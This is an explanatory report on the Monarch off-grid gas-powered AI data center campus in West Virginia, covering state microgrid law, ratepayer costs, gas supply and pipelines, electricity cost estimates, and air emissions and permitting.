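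Under the statute, the West Virginia Legislature's *Certified Microgrid Development Program*, the state's secretary of commerce decides whether to certify a district, and that decision is final. To certify a district, the secretary must find that it would have a significant positive effect on the economy and is necessary to attract at least two businesses.

A district's land must be nearly contiguous and can cover no more than 2,250 acres. AIP and Nscale give exactly that size for Monarch, so their figure may reflect the legal limit rather than a survey. If the developers own 2,380 acres, as some reports say, at least 130 acres would have to lie outside the district.

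The main rules on electricity are as follows.

| Question | Rule for a certified microgrid district |
|---|---|
| Who sets the price of power? | The plant and its customers, without review by the state's Public Service Commission |
| Does the plant need the commission's approval to build? | No |
| May it sell power outside the district? | Yes, but only on the wholesale market, and no more than 10 percent of what it generates |
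| Must it connect to a utility? | No |
| May it draw power from a utility? | Yes, including for construction and for backup |
| May it lure customers away from a utility? | No, it may not encourage existing utility customers in the state to relocate |

The Public Service Commission normally decides whether a utility may build a power plant and what it may charge. Inside a district, the commission has neither power over the private plant and cannot hear customers' complaints about the plant. Monarch's customers would be large companies that can negotiate their own contracts, so they need that protection less than households do. The plant still needs an air permit from environmental regulators.

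State certification does not give a plant the right to use PJM's grid. To export power, Monarch would have to go through PJM's application process for generators, which it has so far avoided. It could also sell only a modest amount. If the campus used 1.62 GW of the 1.8 GW the plant could generate, an average of 180 MW would be left to export.

Residents may find it hard to learn what a new district plans to do. Applicants submit a letter of intent that covers generating capacity, expected exports and any backup power they need from the local utility. The letter is exempt from public records requests, according to the State of West Virginia's guide for applicants, *West Virginia Certified Microgrid Development Program*.

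Other developers are planning private plants, including Fundamental Data, whose project has met organized opposition in Tucker County (Patel, 2026, *Contested 5-GW Ridgeline Gas, Solar, and Data-Center Complex in West Virginia Clears*).

### What has the state certified at Monarch?

When AIP ordered the engines in January 2026, it said it already had a microgrid designation from the state. The designation most likely dates from the hydrogen plan. *Gov. Justice announces Fidelis New Energy to build hydrogen project* (Office of Governor Jim Justice, August 2023) described the project as one of two "high impact industrial business districts" in the state. House Bill 2014 renamed these "microgrid districts" and let existing ones keep their certification.

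CommercialSearch reports that the designation was expanded in 2025 to include additional power generation, but cites no state document. An expansion may not have required a separate decision, since the new law had already dropped the rule that would have excluded gas engines. Either way, in January 2026 AIP could describe the designation as one it already had, even though the project had changed completely.

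Districts certified by January 1, 2024, are exempt from several of the 2025 requirements, including the letter of intent, but not from the 10 percent limit on exports or the rule that protects utility customers from a district's costs. The 2023 announcement suggests that Monarch met the cutoff, although it does not give a certification date.

In September 2026, the state announced that it had also certified Monarch as a "high impact data center", a designation that covers the computing campus rather than the power plant. To qualify, a data center must have at least 90 MW of computing load and enter service after July 1, 2025. According to The Intelligencer's *Site certification rules released for West Virginia's new data center microgrid law* (2025), House Bill 2014 gives such data centers a special property tax valuation and sets up a separate system for distributing the tax they pay.

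The September certification seems to have added little to Monarch's rights over electricity. The West Virginia Legislature's *Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects* gives both microgrid districts and certified data centers help from a state liaison and exempts them from local zoning and noise rules. Monarch already had those benefits as a microgrid district. A data center can also receive the certification while buying all its power from the grid, as another project in Mason County plans to do.

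Nscale's *Monarch Compute Campus West Virginia* calls the site the first state-certified AI microgrid in the United States. The claim depends on the word "AI", because Monarch was one of two certified districts by August 2023. The other was probably a Berkshire Hathaway Energy Renewables site at Ravenswood, in neighboring Jackson County. The Office of Governor Jim Justice's *Gov. Justice announces Our Next Energy (ONE) to build battery storage system* (2023) called Ravenswood a "microgrid business site" that March, five months before the Monarch announcement, but did not say it was certified.

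Ravenswood was meant for manufacturing, so Monarch may well be the first microgrid district built around AI, though West Virginia law has no "AI microgrid" category. CommercialSearch's broader claim that Monarch is the nation's first state-certified microgrid campus is doubtful.

The state's first certified data center was a Penzance Management project in the Eastern Panhandle, not Monarch, according to the Office of Governor Patrick Morrisey's *Governor Morrisey Announces $4 Billion Private Investment*. The governor's office calls the project a "High Impact Intelligence Center", which appears to be another name for the same certification.

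### Will existing customers really pay nothing?

In January, Caterpillar and AIP said Monarch was "designed to not increase rates or add costs" for existing utility customers. Nscale now says it is "guaranteed by West Virginia state law" that the project will not affect local ratepayers.

Under the law, regulated utility customers may not bear any costs associated with generation, transmission or distribution facilities that serve a microgrid district. These include construction and operating costs, as well as costs related to energy, capacity and the grid. The plant's owner or the customers inside the district must pay them. But the rule covers only costs associated with those facilities, so electricity rates could still rise indirectly. For example, Monarch's demand for gas could raise fuel costs at power plants that serve the public.

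New transmission lines are the most visible way for a data center to add to other people's bills. PJM generally spreads half the cost of its largest lines across the whole region in proportion to demand and charges the other half to the areas that use them most. Households can therefore pay for a line needed mainly because of data centers elsewhere. Monarch avoids this problem as long as it generates all its own power.

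The law allows Monarch to use utility power during construction, which could require some local equipment. A separate provision protects outside customers from paying for new utility property built "solely" to serve a microgrid district. That provision would not cover a substation that also served other customers, so who pays for it would depend on the broader ban on charging outside customers for district costs. The costs would probably be small compared with those of a 2 GW connection.

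Data centers can also raise the cost of shared generating capacity. PJM uses auctions to set what power plants receive for promising to be available when demand is highest. The price rose from $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $333 for the year starting in June 2027. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $23 billion of the cost of the last three auctions to data centers, including many not yet built.

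PJM's most recent capacity auction, in December 2025, reached the highest price the rules allowed and still left PJM 6.6 GW short of its reliability target. Connecting 2 GW of new demand without adding supply would have increased that shortage by almost a third. Monarch adds nothing to PJM's demand as long as it stays off the grid, which is the best argument for the developers' claim.

Backup service would weaken that argument. If Appalachian Power promised to supply the whole campus whenever the campus's own engines failed, the utility would need to keep lines and generating capacity ready all year for use on perhaps a few days. The price of that service would depend on how often Monarch was likely to need it, and a charge set too low would leave other customers paying the difference. The worst time for Monarch to need backup would be during a severe cold spell that interrupted its gas supply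 when homes needed the most heat.

The 2025 rules let a microgrid district ask the Public Service Commission to set the terms of backup service if 120 days of talks with the utility fail. The commission has 90 days to decide. Any demand without a backup contract counts as interruptible, so the utility can cut it off. Older districts are exempt from these provisions, which leaves Monarch's position unclear. Hogan Lovells notes, however, that the 2022 program also allowed businesses to negotiate special rates. Nscale says Monarch will draw nothing from local utilities, so it may never need a backup contract.

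Nscale said in March that the microgrid's design would allow it to connect to the grid later and export power, but Cleanview finds no public plan to do so. An export connection could help other customers by adding supply, and PJM would normally charge the plant for any grid upgrades the connection required. A connection that also allowed imports would be riskier for those customers, because if gas became expensive or the engines proved unreliable, Monarch could try to move more than a gigawatt of demand onto a grid that had not planned for it.

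Critics have not focused on these routes. West Virginia Public Broadcasting reported that Kelly Allen, director of the West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy, listed electricity rates among the things lawmakers might be giving away to attract data centers. Allen also said developers' figures usually assume the largest possible project. Amy Margolies, who leads a group opposing the Ridgeline project, said basic questions about its public effects remain unanswered. *New data center project coming to Mason County, W.Va* (Coyne, 2026) reports that residents across the state worry about affordability, health and the loss of local control.

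Nscale replies that the campus pays for all its own generation and that the law forbids passing on any of the cost. The Office of Governor Patrick Morrisey's *Governor Morrisey Announces More Than $81 Billion in New Investment* similarly states that Nscale will cover all infrastructure costs related to the project.

The developers have the better argument about Monarch as currently designed. The Public Service Commission also still regulates Appalachian Power, so it could refuse to let the utility charge other customers for equipment that served Monarch. The critics have a stronger case about the lack of public information, since the state keeps new districts' applications secret and the commission does not oversee the private plants. The Legislature could also change any legal guarantee. It rewrote the 2022 program within three years, and members of both parties now want further changes,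 mainly to local control.

### Tamarack and the grid

Project Tamarack, about 20 miles north of Monarch, will use the grid instead. Starwood Digital Ventures, part of the real estate firm Starwood Capital Group, plans to invest $12 billion in a data center complex there. The project needs 2.16 GW, equal to the combined output of Monarch's 864 engines. Morrisey announced Tamarack's certification as a high impact data center on September 3, 2026, as Schulz (2026) reported in *Second Certified Data Center Announced For Mason County*.

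The site already has Appalachian Power transmission infrastructure, according to *Morrisey touts WV development commitments* (Adams, 2026). That could save Starwood from waiting for a long new line, but the existing high-voltage lines may not have 2.16 GW of spare capacity. Tamarack would also need extra generation, which the lines do not provide.

West Virginia's utilities own power plants and recover the cost through regulated rates, so PJM's auction prices affect their customers less directly than they affect customers in some other states. A new 2.16 GW load would still require more generation. In the same September announcement, the governor's office welcomed the purchase of the Longview power plant by AEP, Appalachian Power's parent company. Longview can produce about 700 MW, less than a third of what Tamarack would use.

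Morrisey said that Tamarack would not raise rates because Starwood would pay for all the infrastructure it needs. That promise covers new wires and substations more clearly than the cost of shared generating capacity. According to Adams, both Mason County developers must pay for their own power and grid upgrades, either because they signed a White House pledge to protect ratepayers or because state law requires it. The distinction matters because House Bill 2014's broad ban on passing electricity costs to other customers covers only microgrid districts. For certified data centers outside those districts, the law requires utility charges to reflect the cost of service, which protects other customers less if regulators underestimate that cost.

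A large new grid customer like Tamarack could also lower other customers' rates. Much of a utility's spending on lines and power plants is fixed, and Tamarack would cover part of it if it paid more than it cost to serve. Monarch does not offer other customers this saving.

| | Monarch's private plant | Tamarack's grid supply |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of delay | Engine deliveries, gas supply and permits | Utility studies, grid upgrades and new generation |
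| Who provides spare capacity? | Nscale, by buying extra engines | Power plants across PJM |
| Who suffers if generation falls short? | The campus | Potentially every customer in the area |
| Who pays if the data center closes early? | Nscale and its investors and lenders | Starwood under its contract, then possibly other customers |
| Contribution to existing grid costs | None | A share through its electricity rates |

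Early closure is the biggest financial risk that a grid-connected data center poses to other customers. A utility may spend decades recovering the cost of a power plant or line, while an AI company can change its plans within a year. AEP's Ohio utility therefore requires large new data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The September announcements about Tamarack do not mention a minimum payment or what Starwood would owe if it left early.

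## Where will the gas come from, and what will the electricity cost?

The gas will probably come from the Marcellus Shale, a gas-bearing rock layer under much of West Virginia and Pennsylvania, and reach the campus through a new 30-mile pipeline. Nscale has not announced a gas supplier or a price for the electricity. At typical costs, the electricity would cost an estimated $85 per megawatt-hour (MWh), or 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, slightly more than large industrial customers in West Virginia pay for grid power.

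### How much gas would the engines burn?

According to Measured AI's *Microsoft's Monarch Option*, a newsletter article based on the state's permit files, the permit application lists all 864 engines as Caterpillar G3520Ks. This continuous-duty model has a listed efficiency of up to 46 percent but takes minutes to start.

Sellers price gas by its heat content, in British thermal units (Btu). A kilowatt-hour of electricity equals 3,412 Btu, so an engine at 46 percent efficiency burns about 7,400 Btu of gas per kilowatt-hour. Engine makers' efficiency ratings leave out the heat that escapes in the exhaust's water vapor, but buyers pay for that heat too, which raises the figure to about 8,200. Wear, part-load running and the plant's own fans and pumps would add a little more, so 8,500 is a reasonable estimate.

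The permit files allow a rough check on the engines' fuel use. They list maximum greenhouse gas emissions of 11 million tons a year for the plant, with each engine running 8,725 hours. If all of those emissions came from burned gas, the engines would need about 10,000 Btu of gas per kilowatt-hour. Their actual fuel use should be lower, because some of the emissions are probably unburned methane, which is counted as many times its weight in carbon dioxide.

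Measured AI also gives the campus's peak demand as 1.8 GW, or 150 MW for each of the twelve wings. That leaves 144 spare engines at peak, fewer than the 216 estimated earlier from a 1.62 GW load. The table uses 1.62 GW as the average load, which assumes the campus runs at 90 percent of its peak.

| Output | Gas burned per day at 8,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| 1.62 GW, average load | 0.32 billion cubic feet |
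| 1.8 GW, peak demand | 0.36 billion cubic feet |
| 2.16 GW, every engine at full output | 0.43 billion cubic feet |
| 8 GW, the planned final capacity | 1.58 billion cubic feet |

West Virginia produces roughly 9 billion cubic feet of gas a day and uses only about 0.6 billion, sending most of the rest to other states. The first phase would take less than 4 percent of that production but increase the state's gas consumption by about half. One producer, Antero, produced a record equivalent of 3.9 billion cubic feet a day in early 2026, according to a Marcellus Drilling News headline, though that figure includes liquids such as propane. The region has enough gas for Monarch, but getting it to Point Pleasant is harder.

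### The Prosperity Line

Hope Gas, a regulated West Virginia utility, announced the Prosperity Line pipeline in March 2026. ENR's *New $250M W.Va. Gas Pipeline Set to Begin Construction* describes a first segment of 30 miles of 24-inch pipe, with work due to start in April and finish by the end of the year. Douglas, of West Virginia Public Broadcasting, reports that Hope Gas called the pipeline a critical piece of the Monarch campus. It would run north from Putnam County to the plant, along the Ohio River, Route 62 and a CSX railroad.

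A 24-inch pipe should be big enough for the first phase, though an 8 GW plant would need more pipeline capacity. Measured AI says the gas would arrive at 1,200 to 1,400 pounds per square inch. At those pressures, a standard flow formula gives a capacity of roughly 0.6 billion cubic feet a day, and all 864 engines would burn 0.43 billion. Some of the spare capacity is intended for other users, which ENR says include homes, small businesses and projects by the energy company Babcock & Wilcox.

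It is less clear who is building what. Hope Gas is to invest in and operate the line, but the permit files name Monarch Cloud Campus LLC as the applicant and M2 WV Midstream, an AIP affiliate, as the facility company. The files cover 24-inch and 30-inch pipe in a 556.5-acre construction corridor. Nscale's companies may be building part of the system themselves, or may have applied on Hope's behalf.

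The sources also disagree about progress on the pipelines. Measured AI writes that the permit authorizes the work and that construction began in April. But on June 16, Marcellus Drilling News' *WV DEP Reviews Gas Pipe Permits for Data Center in Mason County* (2026) reported that the state was still reviewing a construction permit for the pipelines to the site. Crews may have started on one stretch while another awaited approval, or Measured AI may have mistaken the planned start date for the actual one.

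Hope's last comparable project, the Morgantown Connector, was slower, taking about two and a half years from application to operation, including the regulatory case. Hope asked the Public Service Commission for permission to build the 30-mile line in September 2023, at an estimated cost of $177 million, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *M-U Gas Begins Flowing Through WV’s Morgantown Connector Pipeline*. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *West Virginia Greenlights Hope Gas $177 Million Pipeline Deemed Reasonable and Necessary* gives its diameter as 16 inches. In March 2026, the supplier Northeast Natural Energy called the line "newly commissioned" in *Locally Produced Natural Gas Fueling Monongalia County*. Hope allowed about nine months to build the Prosperity Line, which is possible for 30 miles of pipe but leaves little time for permit problems, floods or difficult stream crossings.

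Trucks could bring in some gas if the pipeline were late. S&P Global reports that Chesapeake Utilities, a gas company, was using its trucking business to carry compressed gas to a data center development north of Columbus, Ohio. A large trailer holds perhaps 400,000 cubic feet, enough to run one of Monarch's engines at full output for about 19 hours. Trucked gas would be enough to test engines as they arrived, but one wing at its 150 MW peak would need about 75 trailers a day.

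### Which pipeline would feed it?

A 30-mile line only connects the plant to a bigger pipeline. Measured AI's best guess for that pipeline is Mountaineer XPress, which belongs to Columbia Gas Transmission and can carry about 2.66 billion cubic feet a day. FERC's *Final Environmental Impact Statement Mountaineer XPress and Gulf XPress Projects* describes 164.5 miles of 36-inch pipe running from Marshall County in the north of the state to Cabell County in the southwest. The guess is a good one because the pipeline passes through both Putnam and Mason counties and operates at about the right pressure, but neither Hope Gas nor Nscale has confirmed it.

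Customers have also already reserved about 98 percent of Mountaineer XPress's capacity. Monarch could still get gas from the pipeline if a producer with reserved space sold its gas in Mason County instead of sending it farther south, or if another customer released capacity to Nscale. New capacity would cost more and take longer. S&P Global reports that TC Energy, Columbia's parent, plans a $1.5 billion expansion of the Columbia system to carry another 0.8 billion cubic feet a day to new gas-fired plants, but a utility has already signed a 20-year agreement to support it.

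Monarch needs one contract to buy gas and another to transport it. Firm transport reserves pipeline space every day of the year. Interruptible transport is cheaper, but the pipeline company can turn a customer away when space is short. An off-grid plant needs firm service. More has been disclosed about a Pennsylvania site where the developer Frontier plans 3 GW of generation. S&P Global reports that National Fuel Supply has a preliminary agreement to carry 205,000 dekatherms a day, about 0.2 billion cubic feet, to that site. Monarch would need about 367,000 dekatherms on a peak day. A signed agreement for close to that amount would be strong evidence that the plant had its fuel.

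EnergyTech's *NScale Acquires 8-GW Monarch Compute Campus Project in West Virginia* refers to supply through "multiple pipelines", and Cleanview also mentions access to several. A second connection would make the plant much more reliable only if it drew on a different source, because two branches off Mountaineer XPress would both fail if that line did.

### What happens if the gas stops?

Without gas, the engines stop, and Monarch has no grid connection as backup. The batteries, if large enough, could power the computers during an orderly shutdown.

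S&P Global reports an industry argument that data centers do not need gas tanks on site because pipelines already store a large amount of compressed gas. That is true for short interruptions. If a valve closed at the far end of the Prosperity Line, the 30 miles of pipe would hold enough usable gas to run the campus for about two and a half hours at peak demand, or about a day at a tenth of that demand. A rupture in the line would be worse, because the stored gas would escape.

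The site will store some diesel for its emergency engines. Measured AI counts 66 of these: 48 large Caterpillar generators, 12 smaller Generac generators and six fire pumps. At the usual ratings for these models, the generators could produce about 200 MW, or 11 percent of peak demand. Ross counts 114 diesel engines. Even if the additional 48 are all large Caterpillar generators, the total would be only about 400 MW. With either count, most of the computing would stop if the gas supply failed. The main engines burn only gas, so storing more diesel would not keep them running.

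TransGas, which is developing the off-grid Adams Fork project in southern West Virginia, has taken the opposite approach. Tate reports in *Mingo Public Meeting To Look At Data Center Permits* that each of its two sites would generate 2,400 MW from either gas or diesel. The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Permit R13-3715* (2025) allows 40 diesel tanks of 170,000 gallons each at one site, enough for nearly two days at full output. Storing this much diesel is expensive, and burning it pollutes more than burning gas, but the supply would outlast most pipeline repairs and many cold snaps.

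Cold weather is the most worrying risk because it can affect wells, pipelines and engines at once. In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott froze wells across Appalachia and sharply cut gas production just as heating demand soared. Firm transport guarantees Monarch space in the pipeline, but not that producers will have gas to fill it. A rare one-day outage might be tolerable for AI training, which can resume from a saved copy, but it would be much harder to accept for a customer running services for the public.

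### What would a megawatt-hour cost?

Nscale has not published the plant's costs, so the estimate below is an illustration, not the project's accounts. It has three parts.

Appalachian gas sold for around $3 per million Btu in 2025. Adding an assumed $1 for transport gives a delivered price of $4. At 8,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, each megawatt-hour of electricity takes 8.5 million Btu of gas, which costs $34. Every $1 change in the gas price changes this fuel cost by $8.50.

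Maintenance typically costs around $15 per MWh for high-speed engines with exhaust treatment. That covers oil, parts, overhauls, labor and the reagent for the exhaust system.

Capital is the most uncertain part of the cost because there is no public price for the engines or the finished plant. A nearby project gives a rough guide. Carlson (2026), in *State Public Service Commission approves $2.48 billion natural gas plant project*, reports that West Virginia regulators approved a plant at Fort Martin in November. WV Legals' *Notice of Filing and Hearing* (2026) describes it as a combined-cycle plant of about 1,200 MW, which puts the cost at roughly $2,070 per kilowatt. The filing also included 70 MW of solar, so the gas plant alone may cost slightly less. Engines are usually simpler to install than a combined-cycle plant, but Monarch also needs batteries and hundreds of exhaust systems. Assuming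 $2,000 per kilowatt, Monarch's 2.16 GW plant would cost $4.3 billion. Repaying that over 20 years with a 10 percent annual return would take about $507 million a year, or $36 per MWh at an average load of 1.62 GW (75 percent of the plant's capacity).

| Case | Fuel | Maintenance | Capital | Total per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas at $4, plant at 75% of capacity | $34 | $15 | $36 | $85 |
| Gas doubles to $8 | $68 | $15 | $36 | $119 |
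| Plant runs at 60% of capacity | $34 | $15 | $45 | $94 |
| Both | $68 | $15 | $45 | $128 |

Doubling the gas price raises the cost of electricity by 40 percent, while running the plant at 60 percent of capacity raises it by about 11 percent. The plant burns less gas when demand falls, but its investors still expect to be repaid. They could also demand a return above 10 percent, since Monarch depends on a single site and a young company. A 15 percent return would add $13 per MWh.

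Wholesale energy in PJM averaged about $50 per MWh in 2025. Paying to keep enough power plants available adds about $14 per MWh for a steady load, based on the capacity price of $333 per MW-day for the year starting in June 2027. Transmission often adds $10 to $20, which brings the total to roughly $74 to $84. Industrial customers in West Virginia pay around $80 on average, though a new 2 GW customer might not get that rate.

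Monarch's electricity will probably not be cheap, and it could be expensive if gas prices rise sharply. Grid prices would rise too, but by less, because PJM also draws on nuclear, coal and renewable plants. Nscale could protect itself with a long-term fixed-price gas contract, at the risk of overpaying if prices fell.

The developer can still afford to pay extra for speed. At $85 per MWh, the campus's electricity would cost about $1.2 billion a year. Measured AI estimates that computers for about a gigawatt cost roughly $50 billion and last around four years, so they would lose about $12.5 billion in value a year. Paying $20 more per MWh than the grid price would add about $284 million a year, roughly what the computers would lose in value in eight days.

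### Will Monarch make gas more expensive for others?

A new buyer pushes gas prices up unless supply grows to match. Appalachia has long produced more gas than its pipelines can carry away, so gas there usually sells below the national benchmark price. A power plant inside the region uses gas that might otherwise be stuck there, which narrows the discount. The higher local price helps producers and hurts households and factories that buy gas.

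The developers' side says there is plenty of gas. The Mountain Messenger reported that at Hope's pipeline announcement, the company's chief executive, Morgan O'Brien, described natural gas as the state's "new ingredient" alongside coal. Hope makes money by moving gas, so O'Brien is not neutral, but production figures support the developers' point. Monarch's first phase would use about 1 percent of the roughly 35 billion cubic feet that Appalachia produces each day. Producers could probably meet that demand by drilling more wells, and it is unlikely to visibly affect the yearly average gas price.

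The combined demand from many projects is a more serious concern. Adams Fork's two sites would burn nearly 1 billion cubic feet a day at full output. S&P Global describes a 4.4 GW gas plant at Homer City, Pennsylvania, that will power a data center campus. That plant could use about 0.7 billion more. Together with Monarch's first phase, these projects would need about 2 billion cubic feet a day, close to 6 percent of regional production. Monarch at 8 GW would add over a billion more. Some of these projects may never be built, but if most are, producers will have to drill faster and will want higher prices to do so.

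Evidence that data centers have raised gas prices is weak so far. American gas prices rose in 2025, mostly because of a cold start to the year and growing exports of liquefied gas, which could hide a small effect from data centers. A home heated with gas might use 70 million Btu a year, so a lasting rise of 50 cents per million Btu would add about $35 to its annual bill. West Virginia's ban on passing a microgrid's electricity costs to other customers would not prevent that increase.

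Hope's customers could also have to pay for the pipeline. *Governor Morrisey Announces $250 Million Hope Gas Pipeline Investment*, from the West Virginia Governor's Office, calls the project a private investment, so the state is not paying for it. But a regulated utility normally recovers the cost of its pipelines through its rates. If Monarch commits to paying for most of the line's capacity for many years, other customers may get better service at little cost. If the campus stalls and Hope has no such commitment, the Public Service Commission would have to decide how much of the $250 million Hope could recover from its other customers.

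## What will the plant emit, and what has the regulator decided?

At its expected load, Monarch would release about 7 million short tons (2,000 pounds each) of carbon dioxide a year. It could also emit up to 299 tons a year of formaldehyde, a gas that causes cancer. That is about 30 times the federal threshold for a major source of hazardous air pollutants. The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection has made a preliminary finding that the plant can meet air-quality requirements, but reports up to December 1, 2026, mention no final permit.

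### How a gas engine pollutes

Natural gas is mostly methane, a carbon atom bonded to four hydrogen atoms. When methane burns completely, it produces carbon dioxide and water. In an engine running at 1,800 revolutions per minute, the gas has only about a hundredth of a second to burn, and some of it doesn't burn completely.

Nitrogen oxides come from the intake air rather than the fuel. They form when nitrogen and oxygen combine in the hottest parts of the flame, and the reaction speeds up steeply as the temperature rises. Engine makers limit the reaction by running the engine "lean", with nearly twice as much air as the gas needs to burn. The extra air absorbs heat and cools the flame.

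A cooler flame burns fuel less completely. Methane burns in stages, turning into formaldehyde, then carbon monoxide and finally carbon dioxide. Near the cool cylinder walls these reactions can stop partway, so some formaldehyde and carbon monoxide leave with the exhaust. Some methane also escapes unburned, which engineers call methane slip, because the rising piston squeezes it into narrow gaps around the piston rings that the flame cannot reach.

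Making the mixture leaner therefore reduces nitrogen oxides but tends to increase the other three pollutants. Operators avoid much of that trade-off by treating the exhaust.

### What the catalysts remove

The selective catalytic reduction (SCR) in AIP's January order deals with nitrogen oxides. The system sprays urea into the hot exhaust, where it breaks down into ammonia, which reacts with the nitrogen oxides on the surface of a catalyst:

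4 NO + 4 NH₃ + O₂ → 4 N₂ + 6 H₂O

A good system removes at least 90 percent of nitrogen oxides, but it is not designed to remove formaldehyde. If the operator sprays too much urea, leftover ammonia escapes and can form fine particles in the air.

Formaldehyde calls for an oxidation catalyst, usually a honeycomb coated with platinum or palladium. Lean exhaust still contains plenty of oxygen, and the catalyst lets that oxygen finish the burning:

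CH₂O + O₂ → CO₂ + H₂O

ICAC (2026), a trade association for makers of pollution controls, lists selective catalytic reduction (SCR) for nitrogen oxides, oxidation catalysts for carbon monoxide and organic compounds, and another catalyst for leftover ammonia. The oxidation catalysts turn carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide.

None of this equipment removes much methane, whose bonds are hard to break at the temperature of engine exhaust. The catalysts also have to warm up before they work, so an engine pollutes more in the first minutes after a cold start. Fast-starting engines are useful for reliability, but starting them often would worsen air pollution.

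### 299 tons of formaldehyde

In the column *West Virginia Deserves the Full Story on Data Centers*, the MetroNews commentator TJ Meadows (2026) reports that, according to the department's preliminary review, the 864-engine plant has the potential to emit about 619 tons of hazardous air pollutants a year, including about 299 tons of formaldehyde. Engines of this type also emit acetaldehyde, acrolein and methanol, which probably account for much of the other 320 tons.

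Potential to emit is the most a plant could release in a year under its design and permit limits. It accounts for any pollution controls the permit requires, and Monarch's figure almost certainly does so. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes an average emission rate of 0.0528 pounds of formaldehyde per million Btu of fuel for large lean-burn gas engines without pollution controls. If Monarch's engines ran at full output for the 8,725 hours a year given in the permit files, they would burn about 160 trillion Btu of gas and, at that rate, emit roughly 4,200 tons of formaldehyde.

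The state's figure of 299 tons of formaldehyde a year is 93 percent lower than the EPA's average rate would give. SCR could not account for a reduction that large, so the application must also assume oxidation catalysts, although the January announcement did not mention them. The figure also depends on those catalysts continuing to work. Sulfur and lubricating oil residue gradually coat them, and each percentage point of lost removal would add about 42 tons a year at the EPA's average rate. Meadows, who supports the project, says the state should explain how it will verify compliance, which is a reasonable request given that there would be 864 sets of exhaust equipment to check.

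### What it means to be a major source

A plant is a major source of hazardous air pollutants if it could emit 10 tons a year of any one of them or 25 tons a year of all of them combined. Monarch's potential emissions are about 30 times the first limit and about 25 times the second. The same limits determine which small gas facilities qualify for a simplified permit, according to a state notice published by WV Legals.

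Major status subjects a plant to stricter federal rules but doesn't prohibit it. For a large new lean-burn engine, the operator must either cut carbon monoxide by at least 93 percent or keep formaldehyde in the exhaust to 14 parts per million. Regulators accept carbon monoxide as a stand-in because the same catalyst removes both. Monarch's 299 tons works out to about 1.6 parts per million, well below the formaldehyde limit. The operator must also test the engines, monitor the catalysts and obtain a federal operating permit that requires regular compliance reports.

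So each engine could be fairly clean while the plant as a whole emits a great deal. Monarch has 864 engines, and its total emissions average about 690 pounds of formaldehyde per engine per year. A site with 28 such engines would fall below both thresholds.

Common pollutants such as nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide have a separate threshold. A new engine plant that could emit 250 tons a year of any one of them needs a review called prevention of significant deterioration, or PSD. Meadows gives no figure for nitrogen oxides, but a lean-burn engine typically emits about half a gram per horsepower-hour before treatment. At that rate, Monarch's engines would together emit around 14,600 tons a year, or about 1,500 tons if SCR removed 90 percent. SCR would have to remove more than 98 percent to get below 250 tons, so Monarch very probably needs a PSD permit.

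In that review, the developer of another plant had to use the best available control technology and show with a computer model that its emissions would not cause or contribute to a violation of air-quality standards, according to West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection (2021). A notice for a proposed gas plant at Maidsville lists limits on how much a plant may worsen air that meets the standards. The plant must also not harm nearby soils, vegetation or visibility, according to the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection.

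Other data center developers have kept their projects just below the thresholds. Fundamental Data estimates in WV Legals' *Air Quality Permit Notice Ridgeline Facility* that its Tucker County plant could emit 99.35 tons of nitrogen oxides and 9.42 tons of all hazardous pollutants combined. A plant needs a federal operating permit at 100 tons of nitrogen oxides. Developers often accept limits on fuel or running hours to stay below a threshold, but Monarch could hardly do so at its scale, with engines running all year.

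### Carbon dioxide and methane

Burning a million Btu of natural gas produces about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide. At 8,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, Monarch would emit about 995 pounds for each megawatt-hour of electricity. A coal plant emits roughly twice that, and an efficient combined-cycle gas plant emits about a quarter less than Monarch would.

| | Average load, 1.62 GW | Every engine at full output, 2.16 GW |
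|---|---|---|
| Gas burned per year | 121 million million Btu | 161 million million Btu |
| Carbon dioxide | 7.1 million tons | 9.4 million tons |
| Greenhouse gases including methane | About 8.3 million tons | 11 million tons |

The 11 million tons is the maximum that Measured AI found in the permit files, and the other figures are calculated from fuel use. If methane explains the whole difference between 9.4 and 11 million, the engines would release about 57,000 tons of unburned methane a year, or 1.7 percent of the gas they burn, which is plausible for this kind of engine. This estimate counts each ton of methane as 28 tons of carbon dioxide, based on its warming effect over a century. Over 20 years, the multiplier is about 80, and methane would account for about a third of the plant's warming effect.

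West Virginia's existing power plants, which mostly burn coal, emit roughly 50 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Monarch's first phase would add about a seventh to that. If the campus grew to 8 GW with the same engines, its potential emissions would reach about 41 million tons a year.

### Where the permit stands

Monarch Cloud Campus LLC, the company Nscale is using to seek the permit, applied on April 20, 2026. Morgan King of the West Virginia Citizen Action Group, which has grave concerns about the plant, described the next steps to Ross. The department first decides whether the application is complete. It then has 90 days to decide whether to issue a draft permit. If it issues one, the public has 30 days to comment. The EPA also takes part in the process.

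The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection had 90 days to decide on TransGas's Adams Fork project, which has 117 engines. Its *Engineering Evaluation / Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the application as complete on June 4, 2025, and a decision as due on September 2. But TransGas applied under the state's rules for minor sources, while federal law gives regulators up to a year from a complete application to decide on a PSD permit.

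By December 1, the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection had finished its preliminary review of Monarch and found that the plant can meet the applicable air-quality requirements. Meadows does not say when the department reached that finding or when public comments close. *NSR Permit Applications*, the department's web page of current applications, lists Monarch alongside a different project whose comment deadline was November 30, 2026. The department says it removes issued permits from its list of open applications, so Monarch's listing suggests that its application was still pending.

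A preliminary finding in favor of a project usually leads to a permit. The best local comparison is the wood-burning plant that Fidelis proposed beside the Monarch site. The plant's company, MGS CNP 1, applied for a permit in February 2025. On August 19, the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection (2025) announced a preliminary finding that the plant would meet all state and federal air-quality requirements, and it later extended the comment period. The department issued the permit in November despite strong objections from residents and environmental groups, Tony (2025) reported in *DEP OKs data center-linked Mason County biomass site permit despite heavy opposition*.

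That took three months from preliminary finding to permit. Monarch's application is for a far larger source of pollution and may draw more comments. The department cannot refuse an air permit because of general opposition to a project, so opponents would need to find a real flaw in the analysis. Comments can still lead the department to change the permit's conditions, for example by requiring tests of the catalysts.

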